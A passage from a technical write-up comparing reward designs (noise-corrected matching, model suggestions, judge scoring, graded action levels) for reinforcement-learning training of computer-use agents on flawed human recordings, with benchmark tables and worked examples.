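| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3-0.6B | Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Programming | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 8.6 | 8.7 |

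The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, but it's less clear that they come from removing errors. With one pair of rates for the whole dataset, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. A higher learning rate combined with a weaker KL penalty could have much the same effect. In a test with artificial errors, the corrected Llama model scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with error-free rewards, so the correction must do more than remove errors.

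Chance may also explain part of the gains. In one test with standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the reward but not the spread. This should have made no difference, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. With both corrections, it was 79.1%.

#### One rate for every screen

Correcting for an overall error rate can't repair a mistake on a particular screen, because the correction strengthens the signal everywhere, including where the reference is wrong. In the earlier illustration with 11% wrong references, FP is 0.11, FN is 0.29 and J is 0.60. At step 2, uncorrected Dr. GRPO gives each copy of the slip an advantage of +0.75 and each click on Orders −0.25. After correction, these become +1.25 and −0.42.

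The formula would work with the right rates for this screen. At step 2, every click on Orders goes unrewarded and every click on Wish list earns the reward, so the rates FP and FN are both 1. The corrected reward is then 1 for Orders and 0 for Wish list. But a developer who knew these rates would already know that the recorded action was wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues also assume that the two rates add up to less than 1, which is never true where the reference is a slip. They leave for future work the case where the rates vary from question to question.

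Separate rates for each app or kind of screen might be a workable compromise, especially for mistakes that many annotators share, but they would take a lot of checking. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 610 good and 610 bad answers when its true value is 0.6. Doing this for 50 kinds of screen would take about 61,000 examples.

People would also have to check these examples independently of the recordings. If a developer treated recorded actions as good answers and altered copies of them as bad ones, the matching rule would accept all the recorded actions and reject all the altered copies. Both error rates would come out as zero, however many slips the recordings contained.

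### Adding a model's suggestions

Another option is to dilute the recorded actions. He, Jin and Liu did this when they trained PC Agent-E, adding nine of Claude's suggestions to each human action. A further comparison supports the view that the screens in the human recordings were more valuable than the actions. When the human recordings replaced a tenth of Claude's own attempts at the tasks in the training data, the trained model's success rate rose only from 26.2% to 26.9%, far below PC Agent-E's 36.0%.

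The suggestions could also be used to compute a reward, although He, Jin and Liu used only supervised fine-tuning. Accepting any of the ten actions would remove many false negatives but would still reward the slip at step 2. It might be better to set each action's reward to its share of the ten. If all nine suggestions are Orders, Orders gets a reward of 0.9 and Wish list gets 0.1. In the group with six clicks on Orders and two on Wish list, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73, so the update now favors the correct button.

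The same rule would penalize a good human action that the model doesn't suggest. A keyboard shortcut that only the annotator used would earn 0.1, just like the slip. The suggesting model's habits would also replace the annotators'. If Claude tends to scroll before looking for a button, nine of the ten labels could be needless scrolls. Nobody executes the suggestions, so nothing in the process would show that the scrolls were needless.

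The added suggestions mainly improved planning. He, Jin and Liu examined 50 tasks that PC Agent-E completed and the original model didn't, along with tasks on which both failed. They found better reasoning and self-correction, but no significant improvement in clicking in the intended place. The method also helped a smaller 7B version much less, raising its score from 5.0% to 6.4%.

### Letting a judge score the action

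A more radical option is to stop comparing actions with a recording. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, train web agents with a judge model in two alternating stages:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and the training program saves the screens it reaches.
2. For each saved screen, the agent proposes several actions. The judge sees the task, the earlier actions and the screenshot, with a mark where the proposed click would land. It gives each action 1 or 0, depending on whether the action targets something visible, isn't redundant and helps with the task. GRPO then updates the agent.

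The agent doesn't carry out these proposed actions, so the second stage needs no live websites.

At step 2 of the address example, such a judge should reward clicking Orders and reject clicking Wish list, whatever the annotator clicked. It can also accept both searching and browsing, so the reward no longer favors the majority's habit. The needless scroll at step 6 should fail the redundancy test.

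In the most direct comparison, He, Yang and colleagues trained a 4B model on the same screens with different rewards:

| Reward | WebVoyager tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.5 |
| Match with a reference action | 34.7 |
| Judge: Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.6 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 36.8 |

A gain of about two points is modest and could be partly chance. The references were also the agent's own actions from successful attempts, not human recordings, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a judge helps with human mistakes.

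The two judges led to almost the same result, although GPT-5-mini approved about half of the actions and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a lenient judge does little harm as long as it approves good actions more often than bad ones.

This condition can fail. On the difficult steps in *CUARewardBench*, J would be about 0.34 for the best judge with the simplified OpenCUA prompt and 0.04 for the weakest. Plain matching had a J of 0.60 in the illustration with 11% wrong references. A mediocre judge may therefore give a weaker signal overall than matching against flawed recordings, even though matching reverses the signal at every slip in the recording.

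Judges also make systematic errors. If a judge regularly approves scrolling "to check the page", the agent learns to scroll on every similar page. The judge in PRO-CUA does not receive the result of an action, so it may also approve clicking a plausible button that does nothing.

### Choosing where to train

A judge makes more screens usable for training, and in PRO-CUA this seems to matter more than the reward itself. A matching reward needs a reference action, so He, Yang and colleagues could use it only on screens from successful attempts. The judge can also score actions on screens from failed attempts, and including these raised the 4B model's success rate on WebVoyager from about 37% to 42.4%. That is 7.7 points higher than the model trained with matching, but the gap is about two points when both methods train on the same screens.

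The lead varied between tests:

| Model and reward | WebVoyager (%) | Mind2Web-Live (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, matching | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, matching | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

The gains are largest on WebVoyager, probably because He, Yang and colleagues trained on tasks derived from it.

They used screens only from attempts in which the agent stopped by itself and gave an answer within the step limit, right or wrong, because an agent that gets stuck can produce a dozen nearly identical screens. This removes much of the repetition, but also the screens where an agent most needs to learn how to get unstuck.

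Training on the agent's own screens still gives it more practice with the kinds of mistakes it makes than training on human recordings does, but collecting these screens requires live websites. A developer could instead have a judge score the agent's proposals on screens from human recordings. This would keep the screens that made PC Agent-E's suggestions valuable without using the annotator's action as the standard. Neither project tested this combination.

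### Grading actions on more than two levels

With a reward of 1 or 0, the judge must count a detour as either right or wrong. *Beyond Binary* instead sorts actions into four levels. If the task is to buy a black sweater, clicking Buy Now is optimal. Clicking Add to Cart is suboptimal because it works but takes longer. Clicking the cart icon is a distractor, related to the task but wrong, and going back is unrelated.

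Such grades could help at step 6. Suppose five samples click Edit address and three scroll down. A lenient judge with two levels might accept all eight, and the agent would learn nothing. If each click scores 1.0 and each scroll 0.5, the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, so the agent learns to click. The advantages would be the same if each scroll scored 0.9, because the group has only two grades.

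On the paper's benchmark, seven current general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ranked the optimal action above an acceptable but suboptimal one in 67% to 87% of pairs. They ranked suboptimal actions above distractors in only 47% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. A graded reward from these models could discourage detours, but it might score a slow route as low as a wrong one.

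*Beyond Binary* also trains a scoring model, BBCritic, to choose among an agent's proposed actions while the agent works. Its scores could also serve as a training reward, though it wasn't built for that. BBCritic turns the instruction and each possible action into vectors, with the screenshot as context for both, and scores each action by how closely its vector's direction matches that of the instruction's vector. Training raises the recorded action's score relative to the scores of the other actions on the screen.

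This brings back the problem with recorded mistakes. At step 2, Wish list would be the positive example and Orders one of the negatives. The training loss pushes down hardest on the negatives that currently score highest. If a model already correctly scored Orders highest, the loss would lower that score the most.
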